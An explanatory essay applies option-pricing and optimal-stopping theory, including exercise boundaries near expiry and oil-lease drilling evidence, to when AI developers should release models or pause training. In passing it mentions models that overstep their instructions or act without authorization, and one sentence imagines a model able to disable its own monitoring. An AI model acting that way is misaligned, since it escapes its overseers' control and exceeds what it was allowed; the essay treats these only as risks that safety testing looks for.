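# Expiring options and closing windows for AI deployment or pause decisions

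## Options, irreversible choices and deadlines

A developer of frontier models, the AI models at or near the most capable level at the time, has to choose when to release each one. Suppose a developer has finished a model, but safety tests have not settled how often it oversteps its instructions. The developer may soon lose the chance to release it, because a regulator is about to forbid such releases or a rival is about to take the market. Releasing the model now would earn money and give people a useful tool. Waiting would allow more testing, but if the developer waits too long, it will no longer be able to release the model, whatever the tests show.

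Finance has a well-developed theory of a similar choice, which is when to exercise an American option. This option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price on any date up to expiry, and the market price at which its holder should exercise it changes as expiry approaches. Whether the same rule applies to releasing a model, or to a pause (a deliberate halt by one or more developers to training or deploying more capable models), depends on how closely these decisions resemble an option on a stock.

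Two companies faced versions of this choice in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also left room to extend the delay if progress by January disappoints (Johnson,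 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), so Anthropic, like the holder of an option, can wait, review its progress and then decide.

### The vocabulary of options

A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option is the right to sell at the strike. The holder may exercise, or use, this right but has no duty to do so. An American option can be exercised at any time up to expiry, while a European option can be exercised only on one specified date (Black and Scholes, 1973). After expiry, the contract "ceases to exist" (Options Clearing Corporation, *Primer*, 2025).

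*An Introduction to Options*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator, the SEC, gives the example of a call option with a strike price of $70 on a stock that trades at $68. The buyer pays $2.20 a share for the option. Two weeks later the stock is at $80, and the buyer could exercise the option and pay $70 for a share worth $80. If the buyer waits for a higher price and the stock has fallen to $65 on the expiry date, the option is worthless, because the share costs less than $70 on the market, and the buyer has lost the $2.20. A put option with the same strike price pays when the stock falls. If the stock is at $60, the holder can sell it for $70.

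The buyer who waited too long lost $2.20 a share, the most they could have lost. Because the holder's loss is capped, volatility (the size of the swings in the asset's price) makes an option more valuable. Larger swings increase the holder's possible gain without increasing the maximum loss.

Dividends, by contrast, give the holder of a call a reason to exercise early. A stock pays dividends to its owners, and the holder doesn't own the stock until exercising the call. The dividend yield, the yearly dividend as a share of the price, is therefore a running cost of keeping the call unexercised. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that without a dividend the holder would never exercise early, however high the price went, because the call already captures the stock's whole return. With a positive yield, the missed dividends outweigh the benefit of waiting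 once the price is high enough.

Finding that price is a problem in optimal stopping, the theory of choosing when to act while watching a random quantity. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a text from the University of California, Los Angeles, gives as examples replacing a machine, hiring a secretary and testing a hypothesis. The field began with Abraham Wald's work on statistical sampling, where an analyst looks at observations one at a time and decides when to stop and draw a conclusion. A developer running safety tests is at least as similar to Wald's analyst as to an investor. For an American option, the solution is an exercise boundary, a curve that gives the hurdle for each date, which is the asset value at which exercising immediately becomes optimal.

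### Why a profitable investment can be worth putting off

Economists use the term real option for the right, but not the obligation, to make an irreversible investment or similar commitment later. In Pindyck's introductory example, a firm can build a widget factory now or next year for $800, which it can never recover. The factory makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

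If the firm builds today, it sells one widget immediately for $100 and expects to earn $100 a year afterwards. That later income is worth $1,000 today, which brings the factory's value to $1,100. The factory costs $800, so its net present value (expected receipts minus costs, in today's money) is $300. Under the textbook rule, the firm should build.

The firm could instead wait a year. If the price has risen, the factory is worth $1,650 and the firm gains $850 by building. If the price has fallen, the factory is worth $550 and the firm doesn't build. The expected gain is half of $850, or $425 a year from now, which is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though building now is profitable.

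The $86 gain from waiting has three parts. The firm gives up $100 from the first widget, which corresponds to the dividend. It saves about $73 by spending the $800 a year later, and about $114 by avoiding an even chance of being stuck with a factory worth $250 less than it cost. The interest saving has no obvious counterpart in a decision about AI safety. Without it, waiting is still better, but only by $14, because what the firm learns by waiting is worth slightly more than the income it gives up.

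Pindyck then varies the chance that the price will rise. The firm should build at once only if that chance is above 88 percent. At 88 percent the factory is worth $1,480 today, which is the hurdle for building now. The break-even level, at which building has zero expected net gain compared with never building, is $800. The $680 difference is the waiting premium, which exists because the firm may learn something useful by waiting. Building a factory worth $1,100 is therefore better than never building, but the firm should wait rather than build it today.

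If the firm's lease on the land expires tonight, then, as Pindyck notes, there is no option to wait and the ordinary rule applies again. The hurdle drops from $1,480 to $800, so the firm should build its $1,100 factory today. Luehrman (1998), in *Investment Opportunities as Real Options*, explains to managers that once a company can no longer defer a decision, option value and net present value give the same answer, and the opportunity is worth either the asset's value minus the strike price or nothing.

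Suppose the chance of a price rise is only 10 percent. The factory is worth $700 today, and the right to decide next year is worth about $77. The firm loses that $77 when the lease expires, and building tonight would lose another $100. A deadline removes the reward for waiting but doesn't turn an expected loss into an expected gain.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers both a "now or never" and a "now or later" choice about launching superintelligence. In the first, the only options are to launch immediately or never. People alive today have an average of 40 years left, which Bostrom supposes medicine could extend to 1,400 with superintelligence. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. In option terms, this is a break-even level rather than a hurdle, because it leaves out the value of waiting.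 In the second, the launch can wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the initial risk is high, it is usually better to delay, most often by a single-digit number of years, even though some 170,000 people die each day. The delays are longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. If the risk is extreme and safety work achieves next to nothing, never launching is best in the model. All these results count only the interests of people now alive, and giving weight to future generations could change the break-even level greatly.

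### Matching the parts

Luehrman's article treats a business investment as a call option, where the project's assets are the stock, the money needed to acquire them is the strike price, and the time the company can put off the decision is the time to expiry. The table below attempts the same for AI. It treats a pause as a call as well, in which the holder gives up progress and receives protection. A pause could equally be a put, in which the holder gives up the uncertain proceeds of continuing and receives the safer position of having stopped.

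| Part of the option | Decision to deploy | Decision to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Asset value | Expected benefit of having the model in use | Expected harm that the halt would avert |
| Strike | Launch costs and the expected harm from release (doubtful: nobody has fixed the amount) | Revenue, benefits and lead given up (doubtful: the bill grows with the length of the halt) |
| Dividend | Revenue and benefits missed for each week without release | Protection missed for each week that development runs on |
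| Volatility | How far new evidence may still shift the estimate of net benefit (doubtful: depends on the developer's own testing) | How far new evidence may still shift the estimate of danger (doubtful for the same reason) |
| Expiry | The day a regulator forbids release or a rival takes the market (doubtful: often nobody knows the day) | The last day on which a halt could still do its work (doubtful: depends on how long the halt must last) |
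| Holder | The developer (doubtful: other people bear much of the harm) | One developer, a group of them, or a government (doubtful: a joint halt needs everyone's consent) |

The comparison between a call option and a deployment decision is weakest at the strike price. A call contract fixes that price at, say, $70, but the developer's equivalent is the harm a release might cause, which is probably the most uncertain part of the decision. Waiting can still have value, because Pindyck observes that an uncertain cost makes waiting valuable in the same way as an uncertain payoff. A more serious problem is that the harm has no comparable limit. A stock bought through a call can fall only to zero, whereas a released model may do damage far beyond what its developer spent on it, much of it to people who had no say in the release.

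Volatility raises a different problem. A stock's price moves without any action by the option holder, but a developer has to produce much of its new information by testing. It often repairs the AI model as it tests, so the model it finally decides about is not the one it started with. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that the more a firm's own exploration changes its choices, the less its situation differs from any ordinary sequence of investments. Anthropic's six weeks, which the company meant to spend on improving security and alignment, seem to be an example. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, partly addresses this problem by modeling a business that can deploy AI, wait, or pay for a pilot. The pilot beats plain waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. However, Tewari's model has no competitors, and the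 business in it is a customer of the frontier developers rather than a developer itself.

An option to pause can lose its value while the developer still has the right to use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets three conditions for a useful pause by a developer that is ahead of its rivals: it must begin before risk exceeds a chosen ceiling, last long enough to make the resumed work safe, and end before the lead runs out. In one of the paper's cases, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of learning, but the lead allows only 12. The developer could still legally pause, but doing so would not meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

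### Two sorts of deadline, and three questions

According to Pindyck, a firm cannot wait long when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire, or when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. These two situations correspond fairly well to the deadlines AI developers face.

A regulatory deadline is the date from which a law or an authority will forbid an action or attach conditions to it. Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested new US legislation could let a federal center decide when a training pause is warranted. The leader of the House Democrats has called AI regulation a top priority for the party's new majority, but neither statement includes a date that developers could plan around.

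A competitive deadline comes from a rival's progress, usually arrives without notice, and affects decisions to pause as well as decisions to release. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses between a leading developer and a follower, and assumes the leader can stop alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development but rejects stopping or pausing it altogether, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

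To ask whether the option result "carries over" to these cases is to ask three things at once, and the answers could differ.

1. *Does the hurdle fall as the date nears?* For a deployment, this asks whether a developer should accept weaker evidence of safety with a week left than with a year left. For a pause, it asks whether weaker evidence of danger should be enough to stop. (On a put the boundary lies below the strike and rises toward it, so there "falling" means that a smaller drop in price is enough.)

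2. *Where does it end?* In the factory example the hurdle comes down exactly to the break-even level. One should not assume that it always does. Even among financial options there are price models in which the put's boundary keeps its distance from the strike right up to expiry, as *The American put and European options near expiry, under Levy processes* proves. For a developer, the endpoint determines how much risk is acceptable on the last day.

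3. *How fast does it get there?* A hurdle that stays high until the final days tells a developer to keep testing almost to the end. One that sinks months ahead can justify release while there is still plenty of time to learn more. Two developers could agree on the starting point and the endpoint and still disagree, for most of the period in between, about whether to release.

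## How the exercise boundary moves as expiry approaches

Mathematicians have worked out whether the hurdle for an ordinary American option falls, where it ends and how fast it gets there. In the easiest case, an option that never expires, the hurdle stays at one level. An exact formula gives that level, which is also a starting height for options that do expire.

### An option with no expiry date

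Suppose a firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time for a project worth V. In the standard model V follows geometric Brownian motion, which means that V never jumps and its percentage change over any short period is a steady drift plus a random shock. Over a period of length u a typical shock has size σ√u, where σ is the volatility, and this square root explains much of what happens near expiry. With a volatility of 20 percent a year, the value typically moves by 20 percent in a year and by about 1 percent in a day.

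The firm needs a stopping rule, a rule for deciding at each moment whether to invest, based only on what has happened so far. The option is worth the highest expected payoff that any such rule can deliver:

F(V) = the largest possible E[e^(−rτ)(V_τ − I)]

Here τ is the moment of investment, r is the interest rate and E is the expected value. While the firm waits, the option pays nothing, so its expected growth has to supply the whole return r. Writing d for the dividend yield, this requirement becomes

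½σ²V²F″ + (r − d)VF′ − rF = 0

The first term is the gain from volatility, the second is the gain from the drift in V, and the third is the return that the option has to earn. The solutions have the form F = AV^b, where b solves a quadratic:

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − r = 0

One root is positive and the other negative. An option on a worthless project is itself worthless, which rules out the negative root.

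That leaves the constant A and the hurdle V*, and two conditions at the hurdle determine them. Value matching, F(V*) = V* − I, means that holding the option and investing are worth the same there. Smooth pasting, F′(V*) = 1, means that the curve for waiting meets the line for investing without a kink. Together they give V*/b = V* − I, and therefore

V* = bI/(b − 1)

Pindyck sets the interest rate and the dividend yield at 4 percent and the volatility at 20 percent. The drift term is then zero, so b(b − 1) = 2 and b = 2. The hurdle is 2I, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, had already reported a hurdle of that size for "surprisingly reasonable parameter values", in a model where both cost and benefit move randomly.

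Smooth pasting is the condition for choosing the best trigger. Suppose the project costs $100 and is worth $100 today. With b = 2, a plan to invest when the value first reaches H is worth (100/H)² × (H − 100). A trigger of $200 makes the opportunity worth $25. Triggers of $150 and $300 both make it worth only $22.20, because investing at $150 gives up too much of the possible gain and waiting for $300 takes too long.

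The benchmark of 2I depends heavily on its inputs. Raising the volatility to 30 percent lifts the hurdle to 2.76I, while raising the dividend yield to 8 percent lowers it to 1.39I. The interest rate matters too. Without the interest saving, which a release decision seems to lack, r is zero and the formula becomes much simpler:

V* = I × (1 + σ²/2d)

At 20 percent volatility and a 4 percent dividend yield, this hurdle is 1.5I, so half of the waiting premium in Pindyck's benchmark came from interest. Delaying a frontier model probably loses far more than 4 percent of the release's value a year. If a year's delay reduced that value by half, volatility would have to be 100 percent a year to bring the hurdle back up to 2I.

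Choosing the discount rate is also difficult. Pindyck derives the hurdle in two ways. The first combines the option with a short position in a traded asset that moves exactly with the project, which removes all risk, so the risk-free rate applies. The second, dynamic programming, maximizes expected value at a chosen discount rate, but there is no theory for choosing that rate without a matching traded asset. No traded asset tracks the safety of an unreleased model, so a deployment decision can only use dynamic programming.

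### Why the hurdle falls, and where it stops

Once the option has an expiry date, the hurdle becomes a curve with no exact formula, but comparing two expiry dates shows which way it moves. A holder with six months left can do everything a holder with three months left can do, and can also wait longer. At any given price, the six-month option is therefore worth at least as much, while exercising either option pays the same. If it is right to exercise the six-month option at $90, it must also be right to exercise the three-month option at $90. So as expiry approaches, a call's hurdle can only stay level or fall, and a put's boundary can only stay level or rise. *Exercise Boundary of the American Put Near Maturity in an Exponential Lévy Model* (Lamberton and Mikou, 2018) uses the same reasoning for prices that jump.

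The comparison assumes that the asset behaves the same way at every date, which may well be false for AI. If the result of a major safety test is due on a known day, a developer could reasonably release the model months earlier, when waiting for the result would mean a long delay, but refuse to release it the day before. The hurdle would rise until the result came in and fall afterwards.

Just before expiry, with the price V comfortably above the strike K, a call holder who waits earns interest of rK a year on the strike and misses dividends of dV a year. Exercising early is worthwhile only if dV is larger than rK, which means V must be above rK/d. V must also be above K. The call's hurdle therefore ends at the larger of K and rK/d, as Kimura's *A Concise Approximation for the Early Exercise Boundary of American Options* states. A put's hurdle ends at the smaller of the two.

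With a strike of $70 and an interest rate of 6 percent, a call holder who waits to exercise earns $4.20 a year in interest on the strike. Waiting also means giving up the stock's 3 percent dividend yield, which comes to $3 a year when the stock trades at $100 and $4.20 when it trades at $140. Just before expiry, the exercise boundary is still $140. At expiry there is no more interest to earn, so the boundary drops immediately to $70. Little money depends on this drop, because someone who exercises at $100 with a day to go loses only about a third of a cent.

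This argument ignores the chance that the price crosses the strike before expiry. In *Optimal exercise of American put options near maturity*, Battauz, De Donno and colleagues (2021) call an earlier version of the argument, for the put, "financially intuitive but inaccurate". Their related objection is that it does not start from the standard definition of an American option's value. They supply the missing steps and show that the neglected terms vanish as expiry approaches, so the limit is correct.

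If a developer saves no interest by waiting, the limit is K, and the hurdle falls to the break-even level without a final drop. Some other daily benefit of delaying release could replace interest, such as postponing the expected harm, if the developer thinks harm matters less when it comes later.

### How quickly it gets there

How fast the boundary approaches its limit depends on which of r and d is larger. The table gives the distance between a put's boundary and its limit when a short time u remains before expiry.

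| Put | Limit just before expiry | Distance below the limit | Call that behaves the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| r above d | K | σK√(u ln(1/u)) | d above r |
| r equal to d | K | σK√(2u ln(1/u)) | r equal to d |
| r below d | rK/d | about 0.64σ(rK/d)√u | d below r |

The last column comes from put-call symmetry. A call swaps cash for stock, and a put swaps stock for cash. Cash yields interest and stock yields dividends, so exchanging the two assets, and with them r and d, turns one option into the other. A call's boundary multiplied by the boundary of a put with r and d exchanged always equals K², an exact relation that Kimura also states. The boundary of a call with d above r therefore falls to the strike just as the boundary of the put in the first row rises to it. The constant 0.64 follows from the formulas in *Optimal Exercise Price of American Options Near Expiry* (Chen and Zhu, 2009),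 which also allows volatility to vary with the price and the date.

Getting these rates right took almost thirty years. In 1976 the mathematician Pierre van Moerbeke studied the call near expiry, and his conclusion implied that the distance shrinks like √u, a parabolic approach, for every combination of interest rate and dividend yield. *Critical Stock Price Near Expiration* (Barles, Burdeau and colleagues, 1995) showed that this is wrong for a put on a stock without dividends, where the logarithm also appears. Its method also covers any dividend yield below the interest rate. *Critical price near maturity for an American option on a dividend-paying stock* (Lamberton and Villeneuve, 2003) then proved that van Moerbeke's rate holds for the put when d is above r, and found the extra factor of √2 when the two are equal. This history comes from *Near-Maturity Asymptotics of Critical Prices of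 American Put Options* (Figueroa-López and Gong, 2025), which extends the results to further models with jumps.

*On the Early Exercise Boundary of the American Put Option* (Goodman and Ostrov, 2002) shows where the logarithm comes from with a short calculation. For a put without dividends, the gain from waiting a moment longer at the boundary must equal the interest the holder gives up by not yet having the strike. The gain is ½σ²K² times the curvature of the option's value, and the interest is rK, so the curvature must be 2r/(σ²K).

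At expiry, all the curvature sits in a kink at the strike, where the payoff changes from K − S to zero. With time u left, the kink has spread out into a bell curve of width σK√u. The boundary lies where the height of that bell curve is 2r/(σ²K). If z is the distance from the strike in units of that width, then

e^(−z²/2) = (2r/σ)√(2πu), so z = √(−ln(8πr²u/σ²))

As u shrinks, the bell curve becomes narrower and taller. The required height stays the same, so the boundary lies more widths from the center. Multiplying z by the width σK√u gives the rate in the first row of the table.

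In the row where r equals d, interest on the strike and dividends on the stock nearly cancel for a price near the strike, so waiting costs much less and the boundary has to be about √2 times as far from the strike. In the row where r is below d, the boundary ends well below the strike, too far away for the kink to matter. The net cost of waiting changes sign near rK/d, and whether to wait depends on which side of that price the stock will spend the remaining time. The stock's typical movement in that time is proportional to √u, so the boundary's distance from rK/d is too.

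Goodman and Ostrov compare the boundary to the edge of a melting block of ice, whose position is also unknown until one solves for the temperature of the surrounding water. The logarithm is unusual even among such problems. Mallier and Alobaidi note in *The American Put Option Close to Expiry* that it never appeared in a long series of classic studies of melting and freezing under many different boundary conditions.

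### From the last year to the last hour

The rates in the table are too crude to give actual prices, because ln(1/u) changes when one measures time in days instead of years. The expression for z doesn't have this problem. Chen, Chadam and colleagues (2008), in *Convexity of the Exercise Boundary of the American Put Option*, give a rigorous proof of it in the form

ln(S/K) = −σ√u × √(−ln(8πr²u/σ²))

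with an error that becomes negligible near expiry. They also prove that the boundary of a put without dividends is convex in time, so that it rises faster and faster as expiry nears. Simulations suggest that convexity may fail for some stocks that pay dividends.

The next table uses an interest rate of 4 percent, a volatility of 20 percent and no dividends. The formula works only near expiry and starts to move in the wrong direction beyond about four months, so the one-year figure comes from Kimura's approximation. The third column shows the mirror-image call, with a dividend yield of 4 percent and an interest rate of zero. Waiting to exercise this call is costly and saves no interest, as also seems to be true of waiting to deploy.

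| Time left | Put boundary | Call hurdle | Waiting premium left | Distance from strike in typical moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 0.67K | 1.50K | 100% | – |
| One year | 0.80K | 1.24K | 49% | 1.1 |
| One month | 0.91K | 1.10K | 19% | 1.6 |
| One week | 0.95K | 1.06K | 11% | 2.0 |
| One day | 0.975K | 1.026K | 5% | 2.4 |
| One hour | 0.994K | 1.006K | 1% | 3.0 |

With a year left, about half of the call's waiting premium has gone, and with a month left, about four fifths. But it falls fastest at the very end. The put's boundary climbs by an average of 0.3 percent of the strike per day over the last month, and by more than half a percent in the last hour. The slope becomes infinite at expiry because the distance left to cover shrinks roughly like √u, much more slowly than the time left.

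If the distance at one month shrank in proportion to √u, as in van Moerbeke's rate, the put's boundary would be 0.3 percent below the strike an hour before expiry. With the logarithmic correction, it is 0.6 percent below. The formula is only approximate a month before expiry. Goodman and Ostrov work out the next correction, which would move the one-month figure to about 0.90K and hardly change the one-hour figure. They checked their result by computing the boundary down to a few millionths of a second before expiry.

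The hurdle for Pindyck's benchmark call starts at 2I and falls in a similar way. The call's interest rate and dividend yield are equal, so the second row of the table of rates applies. Solving Chen and Zhu's equation for that case gives a hurdle of about 1.16 times the strike a month before expiry, 1.09 a week before, 1.04 a day before and 1.01 an hour before.

These dates should not be applied directly to AI, because the schedule depends on how fast news arrives and how much is lost with each week of delay. Suppose the dividend yield of 4 percent and the volatility of 20 percent applied to a week instead of a year, which might be closer to the pace of a frontier release. The call's hurdle would then be 1.24K with a week left and would fall to 1.10K only about 14 hours before the deadline. A developer in that position would have almost no reason to lower the hurdle because of a closing date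 three months away.

The last column of the table shows that the boundary moves away from the strike relative to how far the price is still likely to move. At the boundary with a month left, the put has roughly a 6 percent chance of ending on the wrong side of the strike. With an hour left, the chance is about 0.1 percent. Waiting an extra hour loses so little that exercising early makes sense only if the decision is almost certain not to change. A developer who followed this rule would accept a smaller expected net benefit as the deadline approached, but would release early only if the remaining tests were very unlikely to reverse the decision. Any positive expected net benefit would be enough only at the deadline itself.

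### When news arrives in jumps

Brownian motion models news as a continuous stream of small shocks. Its path is so jagged that its upward and downward movements add up to an infinite total over even the shortest period. A price can instead drift smoothly and sometimes jump. If its total movement over any limited period is finite, the process has finite variation. Lamberton and Mikou prove that when a put's exercise boundary ends at the strike, it approaches the strike linearly in u if and only if the price process has finite variation.

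The boundary moves this way because the chance of a jump before expiry is proportional to the time left. Suppose a stock drifts upward but falls by 10 percent four times a year on average, which gives it a yearly volatility of about 21 percent. Close to expiry, a put holder who waits is hoping for one more fall. The expected gain from such a fall is about 0.4Ku, where u is the time left in years. The holder should exercise as soon as the immediate gain, K − S, is larger than that. The boundary is therefore at about 0.992K a week before expiry and 0.999K a day before. In the Brownian example, which had nearly the same volatility, it was at 0.95K and 0.975K.

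Some processes have infinitely many small jumps and infinite variation but no Brownian part. For one family of these, Lamberton and Mikou find a distance proportional to u^(1/α) × (ln(1/u))^(1−1/α), where α is between 1 and 2 and measures how densely the small downward jumps come. This is close to the linear approach near α = 1 and close to the Brownian rate near α = 2. If the price has any Brownian part, that part determines the leading rate for a put whose boundary ends at the strike, and Figueroa-López and Gong show that this is true even when the downward jumps have infinite variation.

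Jumps can also change where the boundary ends, which matters more for a release decision. For a call, the relevant jumps are sudden falls, because a holder who waits can avoid them. Suppose the asset underlying the call with no interest and a 4 percent dividend yield again falls by 10 percent four times a year on average. At a price of 1.05K, a fall would take the asset to 0.945K, and a holder who had waited would save 0.055K by not exercising. The expected saving is about 0.0006K a day, while a day's missed dividends cost about 0.0001K. Waiting is therefore better, even with an hour left, because the chance of a fall and the cost of waiting shrink at the same rate.

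The two are equal at a price of about 1.10K, so the hurdle is there an instant before expiry and drops to K at expiry. The Brownian hurdle for the same call was already down to 1.006K with an hour left. Lamberton and Mikou give the general condition for the put, whose limit is below the strike if the expected rate of upward jumps exceeds r − d. With both jumps and a Brownian part, the hurdle's distance from such a limit is again proportional to √u, but jumps can change the constant. *The critical price of the American put near maturity* contrasts this case with the one where the limit is the strike. Figueroa-López and Gong explain that the constant changes if there is a positive chance of a jump of exactly the size that would carry the price from the limit to the strike.

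News about AI safety probably comes in both forms. If a developer runs a model through thousands of trials and counts how often it oversteps its instructions, the estimated rate will move in small steps, for which Brownian motion is a fair approximation. The discovery that a model can disable its own monitoring would be a jump. News about serious failures also seems lopsided, because each quiet day of testing makes the model look slightly safer, while a single discovery can make it look much worse. That resembles the call in the last example, with a slow upward drift and sudden falls.

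If that picture is right, a developer shouldn't assume that the hurdle will fall smoothly to break-even in the final weeks. The hurdle may stay well above break-even until the window closes, as long as testing continues and could still find something serious. If the developer has stopped testing, little news can arrive, so little reason to wait remains. A developer could judge which picture fits better by checking its records of earlier models to see whether its estimates changed through many small revisions or a few discoveries.

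## What firms do when a right to invest expires

For decades, economists advised a firm considering a new factory to invest whenever the expected receipts exceeded the cost. Option theory changed that advice, even though such a firm holds no option contract. Drilling records from Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana show how closely firms follow the newer advice and what they do when the right to drill is about to expire.

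### How the option rule became a theory of investment

McDonald and Siegel begin with a proposed canal through Everglades National Park. Digging it would permanently damage the park's ecology, but a government that waits can still dig it next year. Some economists had pointed out since the 1960s that the benefits of such a project should therefore exceed its costs by a margin. McDonald and Siegel worked out how large that margin should be.

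Most of the mathematics came from Paul Samuelson and Henry McKean, who had solved the problem for a call option that never expires. The same equations apply to a firm that can pay a fixed cost for a project of uncertain value. In one of McDonald and Siegel's examples, the right to invest in a project that would only break even today is worth 25 cents for every dollar the project would cost, because the project's value may rise before the firm commits.

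Pindyck argued that a firm that invests now gives up the option to invest later, so it should count the value of that option as part of the cost. In his widget example, this raises the full cost of building the factory today from $800 to $1,186, which is more than the factory is worth. Pindyck and the economist Avinash Dixit developed the approach in their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, which became the standard reference.

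McDonald and Siegel did not solve the case where the right to invest expires on a known date, as a patent does, and called this "the important omission in our model". But they described how to find the hurdle for each date, by starting from break-even on the last day and working backward.

### Whether firms wait as the theory recommends

Drilling is a good test of the theory because a well is a large sunk cost and futures markets provide a measure of investors' expectations for oil and gas prices. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, found that firms drilling for oil in Texas drilled less when expected oil price volatility rose, and that the size of the reduction matched the optimal response in theory. Kellogg also estimated that ignoring changes in volatility would cost a firm a significant amount. Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, used weekly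 data on American oil rigs since 2012 and also found that uncertainty reduces drilling.

The evidence from gold mines is more mixed. Moel and Tufano (2002), in *When Are Real Options Exercised?*, followed 285 North American mines from 1988 to 1997. The real-options model was useful for describing when mines opened and closed, but the decision to close a mine also depended on firm-specific managerial factors that the model leaves out.

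A firm can respond correctly to volatility and still set its hurdle too low. *Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2017) examines Oklahoma gas firms that already had one producing well on a site and could add more at any time for decades. When firms added a well, they had waited an average of 22 months out of a possible 240. The average new well had a net present value of $1.24 million, while keeping the option open was worth $2.58 million. By that estimate, firms gave up 52 percent of the option's value by drilling too early.

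The 52 percent estimate probably shouldn't carry much weight, because it comes from an early draft and ranged from 32.5 to 76.2 percent under other plausible inputs. The 22-month average also leaves out firms that kept waiting, since more than 60 percent of the rights were still unused when the sample ended. The abstract of the published version, *Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and colleagues, 2020), does not give the 52 percent figure. The paper's main finding is that neighboring firms' decisions explain drilling as well as volatility does.

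A neighbor's well gives a firm information about the rock, so the firm has a reason to wait for the neighbor to drill. Once the neighbor has drilled, the firm has less reason to wait, and good results may also raise its estimate of its own site. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, which covers wells in Oklahoma and Louisiana from 2005 to 2020, describes this waiting as a war of attrition, in which each firm delays in the hope that others will drill first.

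### The rush before a lease runs out

All of those Oklahoma rights had decades to run. As a right nears a known expiry date, the hurdle falls toward break-even, so decisions should cluster at the end. Suppose many firms each hold a right with one year left, and the values of their projects are spread evenly from 1.00 to 1.24 times cost. For simplicity, suppose also that these values don't change. If the hurdle follows the earlier example of a call with no interest and a 4 percent dividend yield, it starts at 1.24 times cost. As it falls, 58 percent of the firms invest during the first eleven months and 42 percent in the last month. A quarter of all the firms invest in the last week, and 11 percent on the last day.

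Real project values change over time, which would make these figures less exact. But the theory predicts that firms that calculate correctly will rush to invest before a deadline, so a rush isn't evidence of panic.

Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024), in *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, found that firms rushed to drill before their leases expired in the Haynesville Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation in Louisiana. Firms lease the right to drill there from the owner of the minerals. They pay a sum on signing and then a royalty, a share of the revenue from any gas. A firm loses its lease unless it drills a well by a fixed date, after which the lease continues for as long as the well produces gas.

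The study covers 38,694 leases in 1,226 units. Most of the units are blocks of one square mile in which the leaseholders share costs and revenue. About 92 percent of the leases gave the firm 36 months. About 78 percent also had a clause that let the firm pay for an extension, nearly always of two years. By March 2017 firms had drilled in 712 of the units.

Because the leases in a unit expire on different dates, the study compares the date of a unit's first well with the date its first lease expired. Drilling rose sharply just before that expiry, and a smaller spike followed two years later, when the extensions ran out. *Supplement to "Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development"* (2024) fits a smooth trend and counts the wells above it. Firms drilled about 61 extra wells in the last quarter before the first expiry, roughly three times the trend, and about 22 extra in the last quarter before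 the extension ended.

High gas prices are not a convincing alternative explanation. Prices peaked in early 2008, about two years before drilling did. The first spike also remains in the supplement's analysis, which controls for conditions in each calendar quarter. The wording of the lease also made a difference, with a smaller first spike and a larger second one where the first lease to expire had an extension clause.

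### Why a firm might drill at a loss

The study also estimates what firms earned from the first well in each of 73 drilled units. These wells made $1.18 million on average when none of the land was under a lease about to expire. When more than a tenth of the land was under such leases, the average was $0.24 million, and 37 percent of the wells lost money.

A falling hurdle should lower profits near the deadline, but losses seem to contradict the theory, because the hurdle for an ordinary option never falls below break-even. Firms accept these losses because the first well also gives them an open-ended right to drill again. One well anywhere in a unit keeps all of the unit's current leases alive, and the unit has room for several wells.

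The study's model assumes room for three wells. Let π be the expected profit from the first well and U the value of an open-ended right to drill one more. Leaving aside random differences in cost, a firm on the last day of its lease should drill one well rather than none if

π + 2U > 0

Suppose each well drilled now would lose $0.4 million, and each right to drill another well later is worth $0.3 million. Drilling one well keeps two such rights, so it is worth $0.2 million overall. Drilling all three wells would lose $1.2 million, and letting the lease lapse would bring in nothing, so the firm should drill only one. If the first well would lose $0.7 million, the firm should let the lease lapse, because the loss is larger than the $0.6 million value of the rights it would keep. The break-even rule still holds, as long as the firm counts the value of those rights as well as the return from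 the well.

The right to drill the later wells has no fixed deadline, so the ordinary reasons to wait apply fully to them. Consistent with this, 74 percent of the drilled units had only one well. This doesn't prove why firms drilled, since a firm might also have drilled once for profit and stopped when gas prices fell. The low profits near expiry are more direct evidence, but they are model estimates and cover few wells.

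The average well cost about $10 million, and wells drilled just before expiry produced about as much gas as others. Drilling one was a small investment only compared with developing the whole unit.

AI developers could face a similar choice. Suppose a new law will forbid the release of certain models but exempt those already in use. Releasing a model to everyone today has an expected net loss of $100 million, including harm to other people. Releasing it to a few hundred vetted customers has an expected net loss of $10 million, but preserves a right worth $30 million to release it widely after more testing. Because that right is worth more than the $10 million loss, the developer should make the limited release before the law takes effect and wait to release the model widely until the tests justify it.

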